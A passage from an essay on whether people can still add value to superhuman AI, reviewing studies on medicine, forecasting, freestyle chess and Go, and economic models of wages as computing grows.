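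Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried handing selected questions to people, as in the example of the 20 uncertain scans. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception, and recruited more than 420 members of the public. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. On the 952 questions in the main test, people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time and the AI's answer was right 68.9 percent of the time. The best rule for choosing between them got 69.3 percent right, about four more questions than the AI alone.

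A larger gain was possible, because on 8.9 percent of the questions the AI was wrong and the people were right. A rule that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 78 percent. But the actual rules had to rely on how confident the AI and the people were, and the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, it still scored 37.7 percent and unaided people 28.4 percent, so giving all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

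When Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these questions, with a short explanation of each, the people's score rose to 38.3 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement came on questions the AI had already answered correctly, and the gain on the others was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass the hardest of these to people. This helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. For example, given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the AI produced sub-questions about gardening and none about deception.

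The study was far too small to show that a gain of 0.4 points was real. The volunteers were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more answers in their own fields. A stronger AI than GPT-5-mini would have made fewer mistakes for them to correct.

### Trials with doctors

Doctors are specialists, so medicine is a fairer test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews several trials, including one from 2024 in which Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those without it had 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92 percent. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the doctors had to write their own.

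In 2025 the same group reported a trial that tested 92 doctors on deciding what to do for a patient rather than on diagnosis. This time GPT-4 helped, raising scores by about 6.5 percentage points. The assisted doctors did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial showed clear augmentation but no sign of synergy.

Radiologists have given AI advice both too little weight and too much. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, which is the mistake in the Bayesian model. In another experiment, researchers gave radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions about mammograms and said they came from an AI. Accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. More experienced radiologists were affected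 less, but their accuracy also fell.

The largest trials study something closer to a division of labour. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read the highest-risk ones, instead of the usual two for every mammogram. According to results published in 2025, radiologists working this way found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading. This is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists in ordinary practice. But no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't establish whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done by itself.

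Working with AI may also make doctors less able to correct it. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent before the introduction and 22.4 percent after it. This fits Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Critics replied that the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths a doctor finds, so the evidence is weak.

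A hospital could try to find out whether its own doctors add anything by recording each time one overrules the machine and later checking who was right. This becomes difficult as the machine improves. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases a doctor corrects two wrong answers and changes one right answer to a wrong one. She improves the results, but by so little that the hospital would need around 12,000 cases with known outcomes to be reasonably sure that her record wasn't luck.

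### Forecasters

Forecasting is a useful case because AI has only recently come close to matching skilled people. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, August 2026) said they were now close.

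His evidence comes partly from the Metaculus Cup, a regular forecasting contest open to both people and AI agents. Preseen's agent came third in the spring of 2026, and on 20 August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test. De Neufville cautions that the Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons, and he has an interest in the outcome because he works with Preseen. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters still holds, but only narrowly, because AI has matched them so far without outperforming them.

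These rankings don't show whether adding a person makes an AI forecaster more accurate. They score each entrant separately, and the best human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the entrants listed as people are a person working with an AI.

There is a reason to expect people to be more useful here than in diagnosis. A forecast is a probability, so a team can average two forecasts without deciding which is right. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two events both happen:

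| | Forecast for event A | Forecast for event B | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60% | 90% | 0.085 |
| Person | 90% | 50% | 0.130 |
| Average of the two | 75% | 70% | 0.076 |

The person's forecasts are clearly worse than the AI's, but the average of the two is more accurate than either because the person and the AI made their errors on different events. More generally, giving the person's forecasts a little weight helps if the correlation between the two sets of errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's typical error. If the person's errors are typically one and a half times as large as the AI's, the correlation must be below about 0.67.

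In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast more accurately when they were told the median human forecast. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. But those models were much weaker than the agents now entering tournaments, so the finding may not apply to those agents.

If people take their research from AI, their errors will become more like the AI's, and averaging their answers with the AI's will improve accuracy less. A tournament team that wants a second opinion with different errors could also add an agent from another developer instead of a person, which would be cheaper and might be more accurate.

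People may still catch particular mistakes. De Neufville reports that agents cannot open some web pages that people can read, are sometimes too confident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. But he says people have most of these faults too, and he now thinks human judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An agent can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic, so he could hardly check all of it before a deadline.

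### Longer work without one right answer

Most of these studies use short tasks with a known answer, partly because these are easy to score. About 85 percent of the comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis involved choosing from a fixed set of options. A town planner's report takes weeks, contains hundreds of choices and has no answer key, so it is unclear how far the results of a study of hotel reviews apply to it.

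The evidence on open-ended work is more favourable to people. In 34 comparisons where participants had to create something, such as a text or an image, the teams were 0.19 ahead of the better partner. That lead could be due to chance, but the difference from decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work usually combines a part that needs insight with a lot of routine filling-in, which AI can do. The planner might choose what the new district is for, while the AI forecasts the traffic. Neither would overrule the other, and the report could be better than either would have written alone.

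The condition for beating the machine still applies, but to each part of the work separately. The planner adds something if she does at least one part better than the machine. She would do many parts better than a narrowly superhuman machine, but few or none better than a broadly superhuman one. The favourable results for creative tasks come from experiments with much weaker systems.

People have also had more errors to correct on longer tasks. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research problems in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when each had 32 hours. The agents were from 2024, and AI can now complete much longer tasks, so the experts' advantage may have shrunk.

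People are also poor judges of how well they work with AI on long tasks. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on real problems in software they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have changed since, and the trial did not test AI working alone. But if skilled people can be wrong about whether a machine is helping them, their confidence that they are helping the machine is not good evidence that they are. Chess provides clearer evidence because a game involves many connected decisions but still ends in a definite result. Players have also long entered tournaments as "centaurs", teams of a person and a program.

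## Chess and Go, where machines have been superhuman for years

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. Five years earlier, Vinge had suggested letting teams of a person and a computer enter tournaments. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he wanted to produce the highest level of chess ever played by combining the different strengths of people and computers. Each player had a PC with an engine (a program that chooses chess moves) and a database of several million games. The engines caught tactical mistakes and left the players free to think about strategy, although the clock gave them little time to use the computers.

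Kasparov and Topalov drew 3–3 when both used computers, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. Kasparov concluded that the engines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating. Six games are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a machine can narrow the gap between two people by helping the weaker one more. Neither man played against an engine working alone, so the match couldn't show whether a person with an engine plays better than the engine does by itself.

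### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005, the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament with a first prize of $10,000. People could enter with any computers and any helpers, and some engines played alone. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), about 50 teams played in the qualifier. The favourites included two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, but both went out before the quarter-finals, even though the larger one had some human help. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only engine still playing by itself lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine.

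The eighth quarter-finalist was an anonymous team called ZackS, which had won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point. Spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that ZackS was two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, using three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his strong partner 2½–1½.

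Cramton's chess rating was 1685 and Stephen's was 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters they faced. By the usual formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. For a gap of 1,000 points this gives 0.003, or roughly one draw in 160 games. Without computers, the amateurs would have had almost no chance.

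### Choosing openings, engines and lines to search

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of their work before the games. In the third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had already tested in hundreds of games on the site's engine server. They used a common move order because they expected Dobrov to give the usual reply quickly, which he did. Later they played a strong pawn move that Stephen had found in a recent correspondence game. By then they had gained two minutes on the clock, and Dobrov had about 54 of his original 60 left.

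Once their preparation ran out, they usually picked three or fewer possible moves, divided them up and compared how the engines Shredder and Fritz rated each. The amateurs knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged, which helped because the two sometimes disagreed. They also overruled both engines. At move 23 of that game, which they won, almost every engine rated a quiet pawn move best. Cramton and Stephen moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to put his own queen on a worse square before he could advance his centre pawns.

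The amateurs also decided where the engines should search more deeply. An engine of that period searched a limited number of moves ahead and could badly misjudge a position if something important happened just beyond that limit. Simon Hradecky, a correspondence player, calculated how long deeper searches take in *… but they need to use their own brains!!*, an article for the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). If an engine considers four moves in each position, a search 17 half-moves deep (a half-move is a move by one side) takes about four hours. Each extra half-move multiplies the time by four, so a search 20 half-moves deep takes more than ten days. But if a person plays the most promising line forward by three half-moves and then starts the engine, it can reach 20 half-moves along that line in four hours. If the person chooses the wrong line, those four hours are wasted.

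Hradecky also used what he knew about engines against an opponent. He noticed that Fritz 8 misjudged a certain endgame, so he steered the game towards it. His opponent, who trusted Fritz, made the capture it recommended and lost.

### Kasparov's claim

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone. He found it more remarkable that it had also beaten strong players who used their machines less well.

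The tournament is good evidence that in 2005 a person could still add something to an engine's play, and that they didn't have to be a strong player to do so. ZackS lost very few points in the earlier rounds, so luck probably doesn't fully explain its win. But nobody entered the same three computers and engines without Cramton and Stephen, so we can't tell how much their process helped. The final was also decided by a single win in four games. The term "weak human" is a little misleading, because a rating measures how well someone plays without help, and these two knew far more about openings and engines than most players with their ratings.

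Later research partly supports Kasparov. Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues compared people's results in ordinary tournaments with their results in freestyle ones and found no correspondence, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025). Krakowski's group suggested that skills such as configuring the engine mattered more than skill at chess.

### Were the teams' moves better?

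Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the moves instead of the results. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he collected games from all eight tournaments in the 2005–2008 freestyle series and games that engines played alone in the same years. His sample had 850 freestyle performances and 849 engine performances, each at least 100 moves long. He then had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, pick a move in every position.

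Regan counted how often each entrant chose the same move as Stockfish. He also measured each entrant's average error, or how much worse their moves were than Stockfish's. If Stockfish's move would leave a player 0.5 pawns ahead and the player's own move only 0.3, the error is 0.2 pawns. A second version of this measure scales down errors in lopsided positions, where people tend to play less precisely.

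If teams and engines had been equally good, freestyle teams would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places on each measure. They took 85 for agreement with Stockfish, but slightly fewer than 50 on both measures of error. A team can agree with Stockfish more often than an engine does and still have a larger average error if its other moves are worse. Suppose a team agrees with Stockfish on 70 moves in 100 and gives up 0.10 of a pawn on each of the others, while an engine agrees on 60 and gives up 0.05 on each of the others. The team's average error is then 0.03 of a pawn per move, and the engine's is 0.02.

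The engines with the lowest errors mostly came from one series of test matches, which gave them more thinking time than the freestyle teams had, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the teams. But it may also favor them, because they often consulted several engines, and Stockfish is likely to pick a move that several other engines pick. Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so it could have marked moves better than its own as mistakes. Regan had fixed one flaw in an earlier version of the study, which judged the moves with Rybka, an engine many of the teams had used themselves. His results suggest that the best teams were at least competitive with the best engines of their time, but don't establish synergy.

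### As the engines improved

Direct matches between human-computer teams and engines are rare, and the teams have not done well. Hradecky mentions that Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, lost overall to six engines despite having computer help. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then the world's fifth-best player, played Stockfish with help from an older engine, Rybka. He drew one of the two assisted games and lost the other, Klein reports in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*. *GM Nakamura Tries to Prove He is No Stockfish* gives Rybka's rating as 3050 and Stockfish's as 3290. By the rating formula, Rybka alone should have scored about 0.4 points in two games, and Nakamura and Rybka together scored 0.5. Two games are far too few to tell whether he added anything, but he clearly didn't make up for having a weaker engine.

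A more encouraging event that year was a tournament for 30 invited specialists in freestyle, engine and correspondence chess, who could use whatever hardware and programs they liked (Nickel, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams won with a team of helpers, and that he had been winning such events since 2007. His repeated wins suggest that some people still had a useful skill, though better hardware may have contributed.

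People also introduced mistakes that an engine would not have made. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games in which somebody entered the wrong move. In one, a player moved a rook to the wrong square instead of capturing with it, which let his opponent keep the queen and win. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that as the machine gets better, a person has fewer chances to improve its choices but can still spoil them. By 2014, the condition for synergy was therefore becoming hard to meet in chess.

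Correspondence chess gives people the best chance of adding something to an engine's play, because they have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. In an interview in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, said he sorted possible moves by type, such as pawn moves and knight moves, and made the engine examine ideas that neither he nor the engine had considered. He was still using a computer from 2008. He thought someone who merely copied a powerful engine could reach a decent rating but not the top. But he admitted that draws were becoming more common, and he didn't expect this kind of chess to last much longer.

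Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, described how engines changed correspondence chess in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He used to win by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn, but Edwards saw that it led to an endgame in which his opponent could block everything and draw. He found a different rook move, whose benefits lay too far ahead for the engines to calculate, and won. Then engines began to use neural networks to evaluate positions. Edwards won the world final with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

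Edwards thought the main remaining hope was to manoeuvre for a very long time in positions where the pawns are locked together. He tried this in the final, where he spent about 40 moves persuading his opponent to advance one pawn. He believed he could force the pawn further, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn.

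The next final ended in August 2025, after nearly three years. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins came because one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, had died. Ten people shared the title. The ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to play in the following final, and started it with 15.

These draws don't prove that the players contributed nothing. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a team that already draws every game can't do better against a careful opponent, however much its human member knows. But an engine alone might well have drawn the same games, so the results are no longer evidence of a human contribution. Some players want to change the scoring, and readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) discuss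 giving more points to the side with more material when a game is drawn.

### A simulated partnership

Shoresh and Loewenstein tried to find out how much a person could in principle add to a stronger chess engine. They used Maia in place of a person, a program trained only on human games to play as people do, at about the level of a strong club player. They paired it with Leela, an engine trained entirely by playing against itself. When both programs chose the same move, the team played it, and otherwise a "manager" chose between their two moves. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, starting from 500 different positions.

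In the first experiment, Leela was set to be slightly weaker than Maia. The table gives the share of available points won:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 48–50% |
| Team, with a network trained to know when to trust each partner | 54% |
| Team, with an "oracle" as manager | 80% |

The strong engine was a surprisingly poor manager. At its highest setting, it would have scored 94 percent playing its own moves, but it scored only about 50 percent when choosing between Maia's and Leela's. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and some moves are good only if a strong player follows them up. The trained network did better, even though it was given only the position and not the two suggested moves. This fits Kasparov's view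 that knowing how to use one's partners can matter more than being good at chess.

With a moderate gap in strength between Leela and Maia, both practical managers still achieved some synergy, and the strong engine now did better than the network. With larger gaps, neither achieved any, though the oracle still did by a wide margin.

This is weak evidence that people have a lot to offer a superhuman engine, because the oracle had an advantage that no person could have. Before each choice, it played both moves out to the end of the game against an exact copy of the opponent, then picked the one that had turned out better. With that foresight, a player would probably benefit from almost any second opinion, including one from another engine. The oracle also used the weaker partner's moves only occasionally, so the useful ones were few and hard to recognise, and a real player would have to find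 them without seeing how the game ended. Maia is also only a stand-in for a person. Real players such as Cramton and Stephen did much more than choose between two suggestions, and the experiment didn't test that.

### The machine as teacher

People can also use a stronger machine to train for games they play without it, even if they can't improve its moves. Kasparov noted that Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster, at 15, stood until 1991, and that players then broke it 20 times in under two decades. He attributed much of this to engines and databases, which gave children a top-level opponent at home even in countries with few coaches. Better access to tournaments could also have contributed.

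Go offers a cleaner test, because the machines overtook people suddenly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Professionals soon began to copy moves they had previously considered bad, such as invading a corner very early in the game. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play had barely changed for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also tried more new moves, and the new moves were better than before.

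Some of the improvement in human play could be memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves from around the time a strong Go program became freely available. They found the largest improvement early in the game, when players can most easily repeat moves they studied with the program at home. But they also found that players made fewer and smaller errors, and that young players improved most.

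Players can copy a move without knowing why it is good. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach players the ideas behind the moves of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. As Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the experiment, the researchers looked for patterns inside AlphaZero's network that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that were missing from human games and seemed teachable, and found positions that illustrated each one. Four elite grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then did better on a new set.

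Four grandmasters are too few to show how well the method would work more widely, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. Still, they had very little left to learn from other people. The experiment is evidence of augmentation that lasts after the players stop using the machine. It isn't evidence of synergy, because nobody suggested that the grandmasters could now improve on AlphaZero.

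Endoscopists, by contrast, may have become worse at finding growths when working without AI. One likely reason for the difference is that Go professionals must still compete without help, so they have to understand what the program shows them. A doctor who always has the program available has less reason to understand its output.

### From closed games to open-ended work

The rules of chess define what counts as winning and which moves are possible, both sides can see the whole board, and the result is known within hours or, in correspondence chess, a few years. A health ministry deciding on a vaccine has none of these advantages. Chess therefore tests whether people can add anything to a machine's calculation and judgement, but not whether they are needed to set goals, frame questions or take responsibility for the result.

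Chess suggests that when a task has a clear goal, people can remain useful for some time after machines surpass them. In 2017, 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Edwards was still finding winning ideas that engines had missed. Over those years, the useful human work changed from proposing moves to managing engines and choosing what they should examine. There is no reason to expect the same 20 years in other fields, because the period depended on how quickly chess engines lost their particular weaknesses. The 2005 tournament is no longer good evidence that a person with a computer beats a computer alone, because that result no longer holds in top-level chess.

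The definite results in chess and Go also helped the machines improve, because a program could play millions of games against itself and learn from every one. A town planner may wait 20 years to find out whether a new district works. Such slow feedback could delay superhuman planning software, and it would make it harder for the planner to learn when to overrule the software. Cramton and Stephen had hundreds of games from which to learn this about their engines.

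Even a program that beats every professional can have a serious blind spot. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs, without a computer's help during play. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves elsewhere, and it did not respond until too late to a danger that a beginner might have seen. Such failures are probably more common in open-ended work, where more situations differ from those in a machine's training, so people may have more errors to catch there. But Pelrine found this weakness with the help of another program, which he and his colleagues had trained to search for flaws in KataGo. Professionals who had studied with strong Go programs for years had never found it.

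## Whether human thinking would still be worth paying for

A person who can't improve on a machine's answers may still be worth hiring if the machine's time is better spent on other work. A surgeon who types faster than anyone else in the hospital still employs a typist, because typing would take time away from surgery. Some economists conclude from the same reasoning that people will keep well-paid mental work even if machines surpass them at everything. Others think the work will exist but pay almost nothing.

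### Three minutes of machine time

Comparative advantage means being the party that gives up least of other output to do a task. Suppose a planning firm needs reports written and figures checked, and that a machine and a person do both equally well but at different speeds:

| In one hour | Reports written | or checks made |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 1,000 |
| Person | 1 | 50 |

The machine is 100 times as fast as the person at writing and 20 times as fast at checking. But in the time each takes to make one check, the machine could write a tenth of a report, while the person could write only a fiftieth. The person should therefore do the checking. An hour of her checking frees three minutes of machine time, enough to write five more reports. If she spent the hour writing, the firm would gain only one.

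Those three minutes also limit her pay, because the firm won't pay her more for 50 checks than the machine time would cost. If a machine-hour costs $10, she can earn at most 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 an hour. If it costs $1,000, she can earn up to $50. She could earn $15 an hour only if a machine-hour cost at least $300.

Comparative advantage therefore gives her a useful role no matter how much better the machine is, but not necessarily a wage she can live on. Tao Lin's forecast that nearly everyone will become unemployable is compatible with this principle, since hardly anyone could live on 50 cents an hour.

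Even the role depends on whether the firm can hand over the work quickly. If the machine takes three minutes to explain the job and collect the answers, hiring her saves nothing.

A worker can earn enough from an hour of checking to buy five reports, whereas she could write only one herself in that time. But she has to spend most of her wage on food and housing, so she is better off only if the machines don't raise the price of land and energy.

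### The case for high wages

The economist Noah Smith argued in a 2024 essay, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that computing power will stay scarce compared with what people want to do with it. As machines improve, the best use of a machine-hour becomes more valuable, so using one for routine work becomes more wasteful. A computer that can design new drugs is too valuable to use on parking appeals. In the example, better machines could raise the price of a machine-hour from $10 to $1,000 and the checker's maximum wage from $0.50 to $50, even though she is no better at checking.

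Benzell and Fradkin discuss a version of this argument about ants in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast. Even if a superintelligence were as far above people as people are above ants, its time would still have other uses, so it might gain by trading with people. People don't hire ants, though, partly because they can't explain the job to them. A superintelligence could instruct people in ordinary language, so handing work to them should take much less effort, but that effort would matter more as the machine got faster.

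Another argument for high wages is that some essential tasks may still need people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones pointed out that essential work that is hard to improve can limit growth, however fast everything else improves. Suppose a planning study needs $500 of analysis and $500 of interviews with residents, and only people can do the interviews. If machines cut the cost of the analysis to $5, the study costs $505 and 99 percent of the money goes to interviewers. If the town then orders twice as many studies because they are cheaper, it needs twice as many interviewers.

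This is a good reason to expect partial automation to raise some people's pay, but it applies only if there is an essential task that machines can't do, or can't do cheaply. The displaced analysts may also apply for the interviewing jobs, which would hold down interviewers' pay even as demand for interviewing rose.

### Horses and tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that people's role in production would shrink as horses' role had. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the end of the First World War and only about 3 million by 1960. Comparative advantage applied to horses too, since there was always some job where a horse's disadvantage against a tractor was smallest. But farmers stopped keeping a horse once its work was worth less than its feed. American farmers had used roughly a quarter of their cropland to grow feed for working animals.

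Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a similar argument about people in 2025. Companies could multiply AI workers much faster than anyone could add land and other scarce resources. As more workers shared those resources, each extra worker would add less output, and human wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. Barnett did not dispute comparative advantage, but pointed out that it doesn't determine how high wages will be.

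The argument also gives a reason to doubt Smith's high price for machine time. If a company can supply a machine-hour for $10 and sell it for $1,000, it and its competitors will build as many more machines as they can. The price should then fall towards $10 unless something limits the supply of chips, electricity or data centres for a long time. Better software would have the same effect on wages as cheaper hardware. If a machine-hour cost $10 and a new program let the machine make 10,000 checks an hour instead of 1,000, the checker's maximum wage would fall to 5 cents.

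Unlike horses, people can retrain, vote, and own land and shares in computer companies. But most of these advantages protect a person's income rather than the value of their work. Someone could live comfortably on dividends or a state pension even if nobody had any reason to pay them to think.

### Wages set by the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) developed this argument into a model of the whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on an advisory council for Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. For physical tasks, he counts the energy and machinery as part of the computing.

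For each task, the amount of work done is

human work + (computing used ÷ α),

where α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human work. For checking figures, α might be small. For a therapist's work, it might be enormous, because patients value human contact and the machine would have to make up for the lack of it. Restrepo requires only that α is not infinite.

He then divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work must expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, scientific research and making decisions. The economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, such as literature, design, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

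This is compatible with comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should specialise. As the number of machines grew, people alone could not check all the firm's reports. Some machines would have to start checking too, and the cost of their time would set the price people could charge for a check.

Once machines take part in every task, and if all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output is

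*A* × (computing + the computing that people's skills would take to replace),

where *A* is the value of what one unit of computing produces. If all human skills together would take 100 units of computing to replace, and each unit produces $1 of output, the results are:

| Computing | Total output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 units | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
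| 9,900 units | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing. People earn the value of the computing their work saves, and nearly all other income goes to the owners of computers. Supplementary work pays even less than the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, because otherwise companies would automate it.

The limit depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person's work. Suppose an Nvidia B200 chip rents for $4 an hour and matching a worker takes as much computing as matching a whole brain. The limit would then be a little under $2 an hour at Carlsmith's best guess of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and about $180 an hour at the top of his plausible range, 10¹⁷. Some mental jobs might need only a small part of the brain's capacity, which would lower the limit, while inefficient software would raise it.

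The workers' share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations per second and a brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at 10¹⁶, four billion workers could do 4 × 10²⁵ operations per second. Computing would have to grow about four-million-fold for their share of total capacity to fall to 1 percent. If computing doubled every year, this would take 22 years. At the average rate he gives for 1980 to 2007, when computing grew 1,000-fold, it would take about 60 years. More efficient programs could shorten either period by reducing the computing needed to replace a worker.

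### Whether workers would be better off

Restrepo also concludes, more hopefully, that total wages would end up at least as high as before AI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they don't, they must earn at least as much outside it. In the same way, the checker would rather earn the price of five reports than write one.

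The argument depends on computing and human skill being the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo thinks AI would also expand the supply of such resources. Even if it didn't, he argues, total income from wages and land would still rise. That would help a farmer who owned his fields much more than a town planner who rents a flat.

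His starting point is also an economy with no computing at all. Wages today already reflect decades of automation, and they could fall far below their present level without falling below his starting point. In *Discussion*, a published reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a related objection, citing evidence that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than the value of what they produce.

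In the model, how workers fare during the transition depends on whether a shortage of computers or of programs is slowing automation. If the programs exist but computers are scarce, companies automate each task gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computers are plentiful but the programs are missing, a new program can eliminate a kind of work as soon as it appears. Workers who alone can do an essential task may earn very high wages, then lose that advantage when a program can do it. Today's translators and programmers could therefore fare very differently during the transition, even if both occupations eventually reached the same limit on pay.

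### Work that stays expensive to automate

The supply of computing might not grow as Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. In the table above, if computing stopped growing at 900 units, workers would keep 10 percent of income indefinitely.

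According to the same reply, slower progress in chips might not protect wages for long, because algorithms are improving too. From 2014 to 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45. Algorithms also have limits, but nobody knows how close those limits are.

Even when AI can do a job, it can cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform, such as inspecting goods for faults. It estimated that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This somewhat supports the optimists, but a business may have to set up a vision system for each workplace, whereas a single language model can write reports for thousands of offices.

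Bara changed Restrepo's model so that physical work could be much harder to automate than mental work. He wrongly describes Restrepo as assuming that every task is equally hard to automate, when α can vary between tasks in Restrepo's model. Bara's more important change is to let α be infinite for some essential physical tasks, which means machines can never do them. Workers then keep a permanent share of income. In his simplest case, physical work accounts for half the value of output and people receive half of all income.

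He also gives an example in which automating physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating mental work. If computing grows by about 22 percent a year, machines take over the mental work after about 11 years and the physical work after about 92. People receive half of all income in the years between, and eventually none. Bara's labour figure covers only about half a million full-time workers, so these dates are an illustration rather than a forecast.

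The change does little for people who are paid to think. Once mental work is automated, people would earn their income from physical work until that is automated too, or indefinitely if it never can be. Millions of people would have to retrain for physical jobs. A tax lawyer, for example, might have to become an electrician.

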